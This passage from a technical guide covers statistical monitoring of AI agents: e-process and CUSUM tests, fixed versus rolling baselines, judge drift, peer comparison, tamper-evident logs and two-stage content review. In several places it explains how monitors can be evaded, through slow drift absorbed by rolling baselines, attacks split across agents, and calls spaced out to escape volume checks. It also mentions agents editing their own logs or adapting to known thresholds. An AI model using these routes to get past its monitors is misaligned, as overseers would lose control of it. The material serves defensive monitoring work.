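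The *agentnorm* calculations showed that checking repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. A monitor that runs for months therefore needs a test that is valid at any stopping time, meaning that the limit on false alarms holds however often the operator checks and whenever the operator stops.

An e-process is one way to build such a test, and it works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose the policy layer usually denies 4% of the customer-records agent's calls, and the monitor bets that the rate has tripled to 12%. It starts with one unit of imaginary money. After each denied call, it multiplies its money by 0.12/0.04, or 3. After each allowed call, it multiplies it by 0.88/0.96, or 0.917. If the rate is still 4%, the average multiplier is

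0.04 × 3 + 0.96 × 0.917 = 1

so the monitor cannot expect to gain. A mathematical result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that its money ever reaches 20 units to 1 in 20. The monitor can check after every call and raise an alert at 20 units, and the chance of a false alarm stays at or below 5% however long it runs. If the rate really has risen to 12%, the money grows by about 5.7% per call on average, and reaches 20 units after roughly 54 calls, or 14 minutes by day.

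This simple version works badly if the change comes late. After 100 ordinary calls with four denials, the money is down to about 0.02 units, and the monitor has to win back the loss before it can raise an alarm. The remedy is to top the money up to one unit whenever it falls below that. Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions. Each denial adds 1.10 to a total, each allowed call subtracts 0.087, and a total below zero is reset to zero before the next call. This is CUSUM with a different score in place of z − k.

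Topping up weakens the guarantee, because the monitor will now eventually raise a false alarm even if the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. The average number of calls before that happens is at least as large as the threshold. A threshold of 10,000 units therefore gives an average of at least 10,000 calls, or just over three days of this agent's work. With that threshold, a rise to 12% takes about 170 calls to detect, or roughly 42 minutes during the day.

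Neither guarantee holds if the baseline is wrong. Both require the chance of a denial on each call to be at most 4%, whatever happened on earlier calls. An agent that retries denied requests breaks this condition.

### When the judge changes

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) compared these methods on a related problem. Many companies use one language model, called a judge, to score the output of another. If the supplier updates the judge, the scores can fall even though the company's product has not changed. Li calls a lasting change in how the judge scores "judge drift".

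Li's remedy is to keep a fixed set of 200 human-scored items and have the judge rescore one after every fifth new item. The items and human scores never change, so a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones must come from the judge. Li tested three detectors on this gap, with 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items for each condition. In some streams, a newer and more lenient model replaced the judge after item 300, and in others the judge received a stricter scoring prompt.

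| Detector | False alarms in unchanged streams | Lenient judge detected | Strict judge detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| z-test repeated at every observation | 75% | 73% | 73% |
| Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM | 8% | 8% | 65% |
| E-process | 3% | 97% | 97% |

Li calls the repeated z-test the industry default but gives no data on how many companies use it. On a second data set, the test had a false-alarm rate of 67%. Its median delay for the lenient judge was 130 items, compared with 498 for the e-process, but in 16 of the 60 streams it raised an alarm before the judge had changed. An operator would have no way to tell these false alarms from real ones.

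The Page–Hinkley result shows that a detector with few false alarms can still miss real changes. Li set its threshold on 60 separate unchanged streams. This kept false alarms low but left the detector almost unable to detect the lenient judge. Other settings might change the comparison, and all 60 streams for each data set reuse the same roughly 1,500 items.

To decide what caused an alarm, Li runs a second detector on the product's scores. Li attributes the alarm to the judge if the detector on the fixed items fires first, or no more than a set number of items after the product detector. With a strict judge and a limit of 300 items, this rule was correct in 110 of 120 runs. A test with an artificial shift in the judge's scores used only 50 fixed items and one new score for every twentieth item. In 48 of the 60 runs where only the judge had changed, the rule wrongly attributed the alarm to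 the product.

Li's proof limits how often the method blames the judge for a change in the product. Li instead concludes that the method guarantees a limit on the opposite error, blaming the product for a change in the judge, which the proof does not cover. Those 48 runs show that an operator needs enough fixed items, scored often enough, to avoid blaming the product by mistake. A monitor that only counts tool calls has no judge, so it avoids this problem.

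### Monitoring by betting

The betting example assumed that the operator knew what to bet on. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that learns this from the data. Before each new observation, the monitor uses the earlier ones to guess what has changed, for example that restaurant reviews now mention the atmosphere more often. It then checks whether the new observation fits that guess better than 30 pre-monitoring examples do. Because it fixes each guess before seeing the next observation, it can keep revising its guesses without losing control of false alarms.

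Zhou and colleagues tested the method on restaurant reviews, bird photographs and AI-drafted clinical notes. The share of reviews that mentioned atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%. A version that used a language model to propose possible changes found the right one and was the fastest of the practical monitors. A monitor that the researchers had set up in advance to look for the change in atmosphere was slower, because their description of the change did not match the data well.

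The clinical notes came from 60 days before and after a known model update at a hospital's rheumatology department. The adaptive monitors again detected the change sooner than the fixed ones. They also showed that doctors were restructuring the drafts and deleting unnecessary text less often. Many of the rheumatologists reported that the update had improved the notes, so the monitors had correctly detected a harmless drift.

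The guarantee assumes that observations are independent, which an agent's successive windows usually aren't. It is also exact only as the number of examples grows without limit, although 30 worked well in the experiments. For CUSUM on action counts, 30 windows may be too few. The mean of 30 daytime windows is typically off by about 0.9 calls, and an error of 1.25 calls more than triples the frequency of false alarms.

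### Rules carried over to other models

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) reports a less encouraging test. Three models each held 100-turn conversations in which a user reported events, such as warehouse deliveries, and asked a question every turn. A program calculated the right answers, so Şenol knew the models' accuracy throughout. For each model, the difficulty of the questions changed at scheduled points in 18 conversations and stayed the same in another 12.

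Şenol developed detection rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. CUSUM on the average accuracy of the last 20 turns caught 6 of the 18 drifting conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A deployed monitor would probably do worse, because the right answers usually aren't available to it. A rule based on whether the model contradicted itself didn't need the right answers. It caught 11 of the 18 drifting conversations with Llama and 16 of 18 with Gemma, but it also fired in 6 of the 12 unchanged conversations with Llama and 3 of 12 with Gemma.

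The monitor's design caused part of the failure. It needed 20 turns to fill its window and then ignored the next 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, and some of the changes came at turn 34. When Şenol later ran CUSUM on single turns, with the first 30 as the baseline, it caught 14 and 15 of the 18. It also raised alarms in 3 of the 12 unchanged Llama conversations, so the threshold from GPT-4o-mini still did not transfer well. A coding error kept another detector, ADWIN, from ever firing, though correcting the error did not change the conclusions. Operators should test any new detector on a log with an artificial change to confirm that it can fire.

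In these tests, the models received a correct summary of events at each turn. When they had to rely on the full conversation, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns, even when the questions stayed equally difficult. No detector could establish a healthy baseline in that time. Agreement among GPT-4o-mini's repeated answers fell slowly, from 0.79 to 0.64, and long after the model had lost most of its accuracy. The text of its reasoning became slightly more alike, so a monitor that checked for inconsistency would have given no early warning.

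The conversations were also too short for reliable detection. Şenol calculates that a single test on 20 answers can reliably detect a drop from 80% accuracy only if the drop is at least 24 percentage points. Pooling six conversations lowers this minimum to 10 points, and pooling 18 lowers it to 5. The study used fairly small models and arithmetic tasks, but the limit comes from the amount of data, so it would apply to stronger models too.

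A false-alarm rate is also hard to verify with only a few unchanged streams. If a detector raises no alarms on 12 unchanged streams, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 5%, the detector would have to raise no alarms on 59 such streams.

Pooling also works for action counts, but it helps only if the agents change together. Suppose an operator averages the counts of four copies of the customer-records agent. If an update adds 2.5 calls per window to all four, the average rises by one standard deviation, and CUSUM detects the change in about 10 windows, compared with 38 when monitoring a single agent. If an attacker adds five calls per window to one agent, the average rises by half a standard deviation, and detection takes 38 windows, compared with 10 when monitoring that agent separately. The operator therefore needs a pooled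 total to catch bad updates and a separate total for each agent to catch attacks on a single agent.

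## Gradual change and the choice between fixed and rolling baselines

Every detector described so far compares new counts with a baseline, so its alerts depend on how the operator maintains that baseline. A fixed baseline stays the same until someone replaces it. A rolling baseline covers a recent stretch, such as the last two weeks, and moves forward with every window. Rolling baselines have a long history in computer security. SRI, a research institute, built NIDES, an early intrusion detector that learned what was normal for each user and remote computer and adapted as they changed.

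Suppose the support desk keeps hiring, and the customer-records agent's daytime average grows by one call per week while its standard deviation stays at 5. The table shows how many alerts a z-score threshold of 3 would produce each day if the call counts follow a normal distribution.

| Weeks of growth | Average calls per window | Alerts a day, fixed baseline | Alerts a day, two-week rolling baseline |
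| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 25 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 30 | 23 | 0.3 |
| 26 | 46 | 142 | 0.3 |

After half a year, the fixed baseline produces an alert for nearly every daytime window. The rolling baseline produces none because its mean is only about one call behind the current average. The operator wants this if the growth comes from new staff. But someone with stolen credentials who copied more records each week could produce the same counts, and the rolling baseline would then raise no alert while the agent's activity more than doubled.

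AWS guidance warns that a baseline frozen at deployment "will eventually flag every day as anomalous", and that static thresholds miss gradual drift. It recommends rolling updates, with weekly windows for agents that developers are still changing and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. This deals with the false alarms, but a rolling baseline can catch drift that a static threshold misses only if the drift is fast compared with the length of the baseline.

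### Why a steady rise disappears

The effect is easiest to see without random variation. Suppose the count rises by b calls in every window, and the baseline holds the last w windows. The middle of the baseline is (w + 1)/2 windows back, so the current count is b(w + 1)/2 above the baseline mean. The standard deviation of w evenly spaced values, each b apart, is b√(w(w + 1)/12). Dividing the distance by the standard deviation cancels b:

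z = √(3(w + 1)/w)

If a count rises by the same amount in every window, a rolling baseline of 20 windows gives a z of about 1.8, however steep the rise. Suppose the baseline counts are 20, 21, 22, ..., 39 and the next count is 40. The baseline mean is 29.5 and the standard deviation is 5.9, so z = 10.5 / 5.9, or about 1.8. If the counts instead climb by 10 each time, from 20 to 210, the next count is 220, the mean is 115 and the standard deviation is 59. The current count is ten times further from the mean, but the standard deviation is also ten times larger, so z is the same. A longer baseline doesn't help, because z falls towards √3, or about 1.73, as the number of windows w grows.

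The formula applies once the whole baseline lies within the rise. At the start of the rise, the baseline still contains steady counts from before it, so a steep rise stands out. If the customer-records agent's count starts rising by 10 calls per window, its z-score against a 20-window baseline peaks at about 4 in the third window. By the eighth window, the z-score is back below 3, although the agent is now making 100 calls per window and the count is still rising. An operator who sees the alerts stop might think the problem has gone away.

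Random variation adds a few alerts during a slow rise. With a long baseline, alerts are most likely when the average climbs by about 12 calls over the length of the baseline. The chance of an alert is then about 0.7% per window instead of 0.13%, or one alert a day instead of one every five days. Each would look like an ordinary chance alarm.

Some operators leave flagged windows out of the rolling baseline to keep attacks out of it. This excludes a large jump caused by an attack, but a large legitimate jump then raises alerts until someone intervenes, as with a fixed baseline. It does not keep a slow rise out of the baseline, because the monitor flags too few of those windows.

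### An experiment with five agents

In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) tested fixed and rolling baselines on a simulated group of five agents that learn from each other. Each agent combined the language model GPT-4o-mini with a memory of questions and answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 had correct answers that never changed, and 10 had answers that changed from time to time, such as the weather. At each step, agents asked each other questions and stored the replies.

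The monitor sent every agent the same questions, converted the answers to embeddings, and reduced the differences between steps to one number for the whole group. It then applied the z-score rule to both unusually high and unusually low values, a method known in industry as a control chart.

The monitor raised repeated alarms with a fixed baseline from steps 100 to 300, as the agents' answers changed along with the world they described. The monitored value stayed mostly within the limits when the baseline was instead a rolling window of the last 200 steps.

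Helm and colleagues then had one agent turn hostile at step 400 and answer a growing share of questions, up to 75%, with a planted phrase. When the rise took 10 steps, the monitor raised several alarms in a row. When it took 800 steps, the limits moved with the agents' behaviour and the monitor raised few alarms. The other agents' accuracy dropped sharply after the fast rise and then partly recovered, but with the slow one it declined steadily and settled at a lower level.

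Helm and colleagues ran 100 simulations each of a group with no hostile agent, a change over 100 steps and a change over 800 steps. They used a 200-step baseline and limits of 2, 3 and 5 standard deviations. The fast change produced sharp peaks in the alarm rate at all three limits. The slow change produced fewer alarms at every limit, and at 5 standard deviations it was almost indistinguishable from no attack.

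The linear formula explains much of this result. The slow change was close to a straight line and lasted four times as long as the baseline. Without random variation, a straight line gives a z-score of 1.74 against 200 past values, which is below even the lowest limit. The result at 5 standard deviations is the least surprising of the three, since a limit that high seldom produces an alarm for gradual change. The paper plots the share of simulations with an alarm at each step, but it does not report how many of the slow attacks produced at least one more alarm than usual over their whole length, which would matter more to an operator.

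### Absorption into the baseline

Helm and colleagues also prove that a rolling baseline adjusts to any lasting jump. If the monitored number rises by a fixed amount and stays there, then after w steps the chance of an alarm is exactly the ordinary false-alarm rate. By then, every value in the baseline includes the same increase as the current value. This raises the current value and the baseline mean equally and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so the z-score is the same as it would have been without the jump.

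For the customer-records agent, suppose an attacker adds ten calls per window and the baseline covers two weeks. On the first day, the average window has a z-score of 2. After a week, half the baseline dates from the attack, the mean is 25 and the standard deviation has risen to about 7, so the average z-score is 0.7. After two weeks, the mean is 30 and the new limit is 45 calls. The operator therefore has two weeks to notice the attack, or one day if the baseline covers only 24 hours.

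The paper goes further for slow changes, proving that a harmful change of any size, up to a ceiling that depends on the system, can happen so gradually that the alarm rate stays arbitrarily close to normal. The proof requires enough compromised agents and relies on assumptions about how strongly their bad answers move the monitored number. Helm and colleagues state these relationships as conditions and have not derived them from data.

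They conclude from this that monitors face a trade-off between adapting and detecting, because fixed baselines flag legitimate learning and rolling baselines miss slow attacks. They conjecture that no monitor of any kind can avoid both errors against every adversary.

### How far the trade-off holds

The theory assumes that the monitored values are independent and that their distribution stays the same when nothing is wrong. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that neither real systems nor their own simulation meets these assumptions. The absorption result barely depends on independence, because adding a constant to every value leaves the z-score unchanged even when the values are correlated.

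The assumption of an unchanging distribution is a bigger problem for the claim that rolling baselines tolerate legitimate change, because operators use rolling baselines to handle changes in normal behaviour. The paper proves that rolling baselines can miss slow attacks and that fixed ones flag large legitimate changes, but its evidence for the tolerance of rolling baselines comes from the simulation. Rolling baselines will also flag some legitimate changes, since a product recall or a new version can change an agent's behaviour within minutes.

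The agents were also much simpler than those that companies use. They looked up stored answers and did no planning, and the monitor used only their replies. For the 100-run comparison, Helm and colleagues replaced the language model with a short program to save money. The program gave the correct answer if it had one in memory. When it retrieved the planted phrase, it repeated it 80% of the time, roughly as often as the real model did. The program and the model behaved similarly in the paper's comparison of the two. The monitor also calculated its summary number from the whole simulation, including later steps, which no live monitor can do.

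Larger simulations gave mixed results. In one with 100,000 agents, 100 of them hostile, 57% of the others had the planted phrase in memory by the end, and the monitor raised no more alarms than in matched runs without an attack. In another set with fewer questions, a single hostile agent reached every other agent, which raised the alarm rate by 40% to 80% in groups of at least 1,000. That increase was statistically significant, but an operator without a clean copy of the system for comparison would struggle to recognise it.

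The general impossibility remains a conjecture, and it concerns monitors that must catch every possible adversary. A monitor can be useful without meeting that standard. If hiring and theft produce the same counts, no rule applied to those counts can separate them, but an operator can also measure the workload. Suppose the support desk usually handles 10 customer requests per window and the agent makes 20 calls, or two per request. The ratio stays at two if requests grow to 15 and calls to 30, but it rises to three if an attacker adds 10 calls while requests stay at 10. A monitor with a fixed baseline for calls per request would flag the theft and not the growth, unless the attacker could also create plausible requests.

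### CUSUM with a rolling baseline

CUSUM adds up small deviations, so it can detect slow change if the baseline is fixed. With a rolling baseline, the deviations shrink as data from after the change enters the baseline, and once the baseline contains only such data, there are no deviations left to add. Helm and colleagues point out that this is a property of the baseline, not of the statistic computed from it.

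The length of a rolling baseline determines how much deviation CUSUM can accumulate before the baseline catches up with a change. Suppose the average jumps by one standard deviation, and CUSUM uses the usual allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5. With a two-week baseline, the deviation hardly shrinks in the first hour, so CUSUM raises an alert after about ten windows. With a 20-window baseline, the deviation shrinks by a twentieth of its original size in each window and equals the allowance after ten windows. By then, the total has reached only about 2.75 on average, and it begins to fall.

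Growth of one call per week is harder to detect, even with a two-week baseline. The rolling mean is always about one call behind, or 0.2 standard deviations, which is below the allowance. By the approximation used earlier, CUSUM would raise an alert about every 190 windows, compared with every 465 without growth. Alerts would be no more frequent after a year of growth, when the average had reached 72 calls, than in the first month. With a fixed baseline, CUSUM would raise an alert about every four windows by the tenth week, whether or not the growth was legitimate.

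Helm and colleagues suggest running a z-score rule and CUSUM together on a rolling baseline, because one may detect a slow change that the other misses. They have not tested this.

### Prediction errors in simulated robots

Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, studied slow change in a different kind of agent, a program trained by trial and error to move a simulated robot. A second program predicted the robot's next sensor readings. The monitor compared the prediction errors with those from the first 300 steps of each run, so its baseline was fixed. Hong added a growing error to the sensor readings over the remaining 700 steps.

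The detectors almost never distinguished drift below a threshold speed from ordinary variation, but almost always detected drift that was slightly faster. This happened with all three types of detector and all four robots, though the threshold varied. For one robot, it ranged from about 0.0003 to 0.004 units per step, depending on the detector's settings.

A fixed baseline therefore does not guarantee that a monitor will catch slow drift. But the threshold probably depends partly on the length of the runs. Every run ended 700 steps after the drift began, and a drift half as fast takes twice as long to reach the same size. An operator who watches an agent for months has more time to detect slow drift.

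Hong also tried CUSUM, which raised false alarms in more than 95% of cases without drift. Hong's explanation is that CUSUM assumes steady random variation, while the prediction errors wandered even when nothing was wrong. That fits CUSUM's sensitivity to errors in the baseline mean, but Hong does not give the CUSUM settings, so we cannot tell whether a higher limit would have fixed the problem. For one robot, other detectors also fired in 12% to 44% of runs with almost no drift.

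None of the detectors caught sensor errors that swung regularly back and forth. Hong argues that the positive and negative errors cancel out, but the monitor squares its prediction errors, so they cannot cancel in that way. The swings also stayed the same size, whereas steady drift at the same setting had grown 700 times larger by the end of the run, so the comparison does not show that regular swings are undetectable in general.

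One robot could fall over within 25 steps of the drift starting, before the main detector had the roughly 50 steps of data it needed.

### Keeping an older baseline for comparison

An operator can use a rolling baseline for daily alerts and compare it with an older one to look for slow change. Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, describe such a system at the retailer Target. A language model scores the relevance of product recommendations from 1 to 10 every four hours. The monitor compares each run with the average of the past 7 days to find sudden drops. To find gradual ones, it compares the 7-day average with the 30-day average and sends a warning if the 7-day average is at least 1 point lower.

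The 30-day average also moves, so it still absorbs gradual change, but more slowly. If the score falls steadily, the 7-day average is 3.5 days behind and the 30-day average is 15 days behind. The gap between them equals the amount the score falls in 11.5 days. It reaches 1 point only if the score falls by at least 2.6 points a month. At 2 points a month, the gap stays below 0.8, so the average could drop from 5.5 to 1.5 in two months without triggering this check. Nesen and colleagues describe their thresholds as initial heuristics and have not yet measured detection delays or false-alarm rates.

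*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a wider separation. It would require every monitor to keep a short-term rolling baseline (24 hours is recommended) and a long-term reference (90 days), and to treat a significant divergence between them as a warning sign. AEBA is an internet-draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It has no formal standing, expires on 17 October 2026 and reports no tests.

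For the customer-records agent, growth of one call per week would put the two averages about 6.4 calls apart. This gap would be obvious, because the daytime average for a single day has a random error of only about 0.4 calls if windows are independent. Testing single windows is far less sensitive, since 6.4 extra calls in one window give a z-score of 1.3. The draft does not define "significant". A 24-hour baseline would also diverge every weekend if the support desk were quieter then, and a seven-day average avoids this problem.

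A baseline that stays fixed until someone reviews it is safer than either design, because slow growth must eventually reach any limit. It doesn't have to produce 142 alerts a day. Suppose the monitor compares each week's average with the last approved baseline and triggers one review when the difference reaches 25%. If the average grows by one call per week, the first review comes after five weeks, when the average reaches 25 calls. If the operator approves a new baseline each time, the monitor triggers three reviews in half a year.

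### Caps and long totals

An absolute cap is a limit that does not depend on the agent's history. If the operator caps the customer-records agent at 60 calls per window, a rolling limit can rise only that far. With growth of one call per week, the agent would start reaching the cap after about 25 weeks, and someone would have to decide whether to raise it. The cap cannot detect changes below it, so the operator should base it on what the job could plausibly require, using facts such as the number of support staff and how fast they can handle calls. Caps are especially useful for rare and serious actions. If nobody needs more than ten exports of customer lists in a day, the operator should look into an eleventh even if the number has grown gradually.

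Totals over several weeks can reveal changes too small to show in any single window. In four weeks, the agent makes about 80,640 daytime calls, with a standard deviation of about 320 if windows are independent. One extra call per window adds 4,032 to the total, or almost 13 standard deviations. In practice, uncertainty about the workload is much larger than this random error. If customers make 5% more requests in a month, the total also rises by 4,032 calls.

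The operator should therefore choose totals that are easy to predict from the workload. One example is the number of different customers whose records the agent read minus the number who contacted the support desk, which should stay near zero as the business grows. A four-week total can take up to four weeks to reveal a problem, so it supplements faster alerts but cannot replace them.

### Comparing agents with their peers

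A peer group is a set of agents that do the same job, and its current behaviour can serve as the baseline for each member. Suppose ten copies of the customer-records agent share the work evenly. If new staff raise every copy's average from 20 calls to 30, each copy still matches the average of the other nine. If only one copy rises to 30, it is 10 calls above its peers. Over a day, the random error in that difference is about 0.4 calls, so the change is detectable however slowly it happened.

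Sharif includes peer groups in AEBA to provide a baseline that a change in one agent cannot shift by much. The draft requires a recognised authority to sign the list of members, because an agent in the wrong group could get a much looser limit. This could happen if an agent that looks up records were grouped with agents that process them in bulk.

The comparison fails when all the agents change together, as they would after a bad update. It can also fail when agents influence each other. In the simulations by Helm and colleagues, the planted phrase spread from the hostile agent into the memories of the others, so the whole group changed. Agents that share a memory or read each other's messages are therefore poor references for one another. A company with only one agent for each job can't make the comparison, because it has no peer group.

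### Replacing the baseline after a review

The release of a new version of an agent is a natural time to replace a fixed baseline, because the operator expects the agent's behaviour to change and knows when. AWS advises showing anomalies and deployments on the same dashboard. Sharif would require a signed record of every change to the agent's code, software components or model. A sudden shift in the baseline without such a record would raise an alert.

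The operator can measure part of the new baseline before the version goes live. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends running an agent repeatedly on the same task, with the model version, settings, tools and starting memory unchanged. The spread of the results shows how much the agent's behaviour varies on its own. Because the task is fixed, the runs do not show how much the workload varies, so the operator still needs live data to set a limit on calls per window.

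Before approving a new baseline, someone should check that it would still catch known problems. The faulty loop in an earlier example produced about 44 calls per window. With a mean of 20, the limit is 35 and the loop triggers an alert, but if the operator approves a mean of 30, the limit rises to 45 and the monitor misses the loop. Wang's drift detector for coding agents includes a similar check. Users mark its alerts as right or wrong, and the software proposes new example sentences, then runs the full evaluation on both the old and new sets. That evaluation reuses the prompts Wang used to set the thresholds, so it may not show how the new examples would perform in real use.

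There can also be a legal reason to keep the original baseline. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that a change to a system counts as a "substantial modification" under the EU's AI Act when it was not foreseen in the provider's initial assessment and either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. The paper recommends saving an agent's tools, memory and policies at set intervals, comparing its behaviour with the baseline from the initial assessment, and carrying out a documented reassessment if drift exceeds a threshold. A provider that kept only a two-week rolling baseline could not make this comparison.

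If an analyst approves every request to update a fixed baseline because the last five were harmless, the baseline becomes a slow rolling one. Each request should therefore include evidence of what caused the change in behaviour, such as the number of new staff or the calls per customer request.

### Protecting the baseline data

All these defences rely on accurate records. Someone who can edit the log or the stored baseline can raise a limit without changing the agent's behaviour. The agent's account should therefore not have write access to either, and the operator should keep a copy of each approved baseline elsewhere.

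AEBA would also make log tampering visible. Each log record carries a digital signature, a sequence number and a hash of the previous record (a short code that changes if anyone alters that record). If someone deletes the line that shows a denied export at 10:02:33, the next line's sequence number is wrong and its hash doesn't match the line now before it. Baselines shared between systems also need a signature and an expiry date. An agent that knows a monitor's thresholds may adjust its behaviour to them, so the draft forbids disclosing them to agents.

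Signatures protect against false records but not against harmful behaviour that is logged correctly. If the customer-records agent makes more calls each week, its signed records will enter a rolling baseline like any others. Sharif acknowledges that AEBA cannot detect an agent whose behaviour is harmful but always within its baseline. A fixed baseline likewise cannot detect any attack that was already under way during the warm-up period.

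## Combining statistical monitors with review of content

A monitor that counts actions cannot detect harm that looks like ordinary work. For instance, an email that sends a customer's record to a stranger adds only one call to the window's count.

Misuse of a permitted tool can be even harder to detect. If an employee uses the agent to read his neighbours' records in place of some ordinary lookups, even the total stays at 20. Someone would have to compare the lookups with the support desk's open requests, or read the conversation, to notice that nobody had called about those accounts.

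An attacker can also divide the work among several agents. Suppose they add one call per window to each of 25 copies of the customer-records agent. Each copy's average rises by 0.2 standard deviations, so CUSUM on a single copy would take about 190 windows to raise an alert. The total across all 25 copies normally averages 500 calls per window, with a standard deviation of 25 if the copies vary independently. The attack raises that total by one standard deviation, which CUSUM detects in about ten windows. In practice, copies that serve the same support desk get busy together, so the total varies more and detection takes longer.

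Chetan Arora, the Monash University academic who commented on the Medicare incident, told The Indian Express that current monitoring systems are particularly likely to miss four kinds of behaviour. The table pairs each with a remedy, which Arora did not give:

| Behaviour | What could reveal it |
| --- | --- |
| Slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic | A fixed baseline with CUSUM, or totals over several weeks |
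| Coordination that is visible only at the level of the group | Counts pooled across agents, or taken for each shared resource |
| An agent editing its own activity logs | Logs that the agent cannot write to |
| An authorised tool used for a purpose nobody intended | A person or a language model that reads the session |

Whoever reads the session must know what the agent is for. Arora argues that a monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against, and that organisations are deploying agents without clearly specifying one. For the customer-records agent, it would help a great deal to state in one sentence that the agent may read a customer's record only while that customer has an open request.

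### A cheap first pass and a slower second one

Reading every session takes a lot of time and computation, so some monitors work in two stages. A statistical pass covers all activity and selects the unusual sessions, and a language model or a person then reads only those.

In the earlier example with 1,000 agents, 144 of the 1.44 million daily tests cover bad behaviour. A 3σ first pass catches 90% of them, which gives 130 real alerts and 1,944 false ones. Suppose the second stage keeps 80% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones. That leaves 104 real alerts and 97 false ones, so precision rises from 6% to 52%. At twenty minutes per alert, the analysts' work falls from 691 hours a day to 67. But detection falls from 90% to 72%, because the second stage dismisses 26 real alerts.

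The next table keeps the same second stage and changes the first-pass threshold. It assumes that ordinary scores follow a normal curve.

| First pass | Alerts to read | Real alerts left | False alerts left | Precision | Detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2σ | about 32,900 | 114 | about 1,640 | 7% | 79% |
| 3σ | 2,074 | 104 | 97 | 52% | 72% |
| 4σ | 134 | 70 | 2 | 97% | 49% |

At 2σ, the second stage has to read almost 31,000 more alerts a day than at 3σ to find ten more bad windows.

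The 80% and 5% are assumptions, and the 5% may be optimistic because the false alerts that reach the second stage include unusual work. Product recalls and bulk reports, for example, may look like theft to a content reviewer too. Although Snowflake's detector analysed whole sessions, reviewers confirmed only 3.4% of what it flagged. Heavier tails would raise the false alerts at 3σ to about 5,200. The second stage would leave 260 of them, for a precision of 29%.

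The second stage cannot catch anything that the first pass didn't select. With a 3σ first pass, more than 99.8% of tests never reach the second stage. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied a related design in which one AI system reviews each action before it runs. According to The Indian Express, they found that an action may fall outside the monitor's criteria, never reach the monitor, evade detection, or be wrongly cleared by a human reviewer.

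An operator can reduce this gap by sending some actions straight to the second stage, whatever the count. For the customer-records agent, it would be sensible to send every email to an address outside the company. Sending a random sample of other windows also helps, but mainly against harm that recurs. If the second stage reads 1% of windows and recognises 80% of the bad ones it reads, it has a 0.8% chance of catching a single bad window. If the same harm occurs once a day for 90 days, the chance of catching it at least once is 51%.

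### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

Google released a commercial monitor of this type in private preview in September 2026. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers. The first uses statistical and lightweight machine-learning models to pick out unusual sessions from all traffic. The second analyses the flagged sessions and produces a verdict with a plain-language explanation. The third examines individual tool calls and the history of their parameters.

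Help Net Security's *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* describes an example. A user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time, and the agent calls its listing tool repeatedly, starting further down the list each time, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call fails or breaks an explicit policy. The first layer flags the session for its volume and repetition, and the second reads the exchange and identifies systematic scraping. The system reports a critical finding with a probability of 95%, and recommends limiting or blocking the tool for that user and adding authorisation checks for bulk access.

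The example shows what each layer does, but not how often the layers are right. An employee doing a stocktake might produce exactly the same session. Neither Google's documentation nor Help Net Security's article gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, so readers cannot tell whether findings with a stated probability of 95% are correct 95% of the time.

A user might also avoid detection by the first layer by spacing out calls. Retrieving a catalogue of 5,000 items takes 50 calls at 100 items each. Those calls stand out if they are made within five minutes, but at one every 15 minutes they take twelve and a half hours and barely change the call volume. The first layer could still detect the steadily rising starting points if it tracks parameters, but the documentation doesn't specify which measures it uses.

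The analysis runs outside the agent's live workflow, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but the agent may have finished the task before the findings are ready. An application can retrieve the findings and block later calls or halt a later turn. The service also requires logs that contain the text of prompts and responses, which the log in the running example leaves out. It covers only agents built with Google's development kit and run on Google's platform, and the operator must enable it first.

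A Google engineer told Help Net Security that users will be able to write their own detectors and test how accurate those detectors are on past traffic, which would help with the missing error rates.

### Following the sequence of actions

A monitor can also follow the order of an agent's actions without reading any text. In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) tested one that tracks how risky an agent's situation has become. After each step, it records the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether it can undo what it has done. Twelve rules convert these into one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. Reading a sensitive customer record would put an agent at the mild level. If it then emailed someone outside the company, it would move to violated, because it had combined sensitive data with an irreversible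 network action.

Dhodapkar and Pishori used 285 recorded runs to estimate how often an agent moves from one level to another in a single step. They modelled these moves as a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. An agent at the mild level has a 13% chance of moving to the violated level in the next step and a 46% chance of reaching it within five steps. The five-step chance is 85% in communication tasks but below 5% in system administration and debugging. The monitor raises an alert when the chance for the current task type passes a threshold.

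The test used another 72 runs, 38 of which ended in a violation. A keyword monitor flagged any use of a network tool and any code run on sensitive data. A language model, Claude Haiku, judged each step either alone or with the last three actions as context.

| Monitor | Violations detected (95% interval) | Safe runs flagged (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keywords | 44.7% (30–60%) | 55.9% (39–71%) |
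| Language-model judge, one step | 52.6% (37–68%) | 38.2% (24–55%) |
| Language-model judge, three steps | 57.9% (42–72%) | 47.1% (31–63%) |
| Markov chain | 94.7% (83–99%) | 11.8% (5–27%) |

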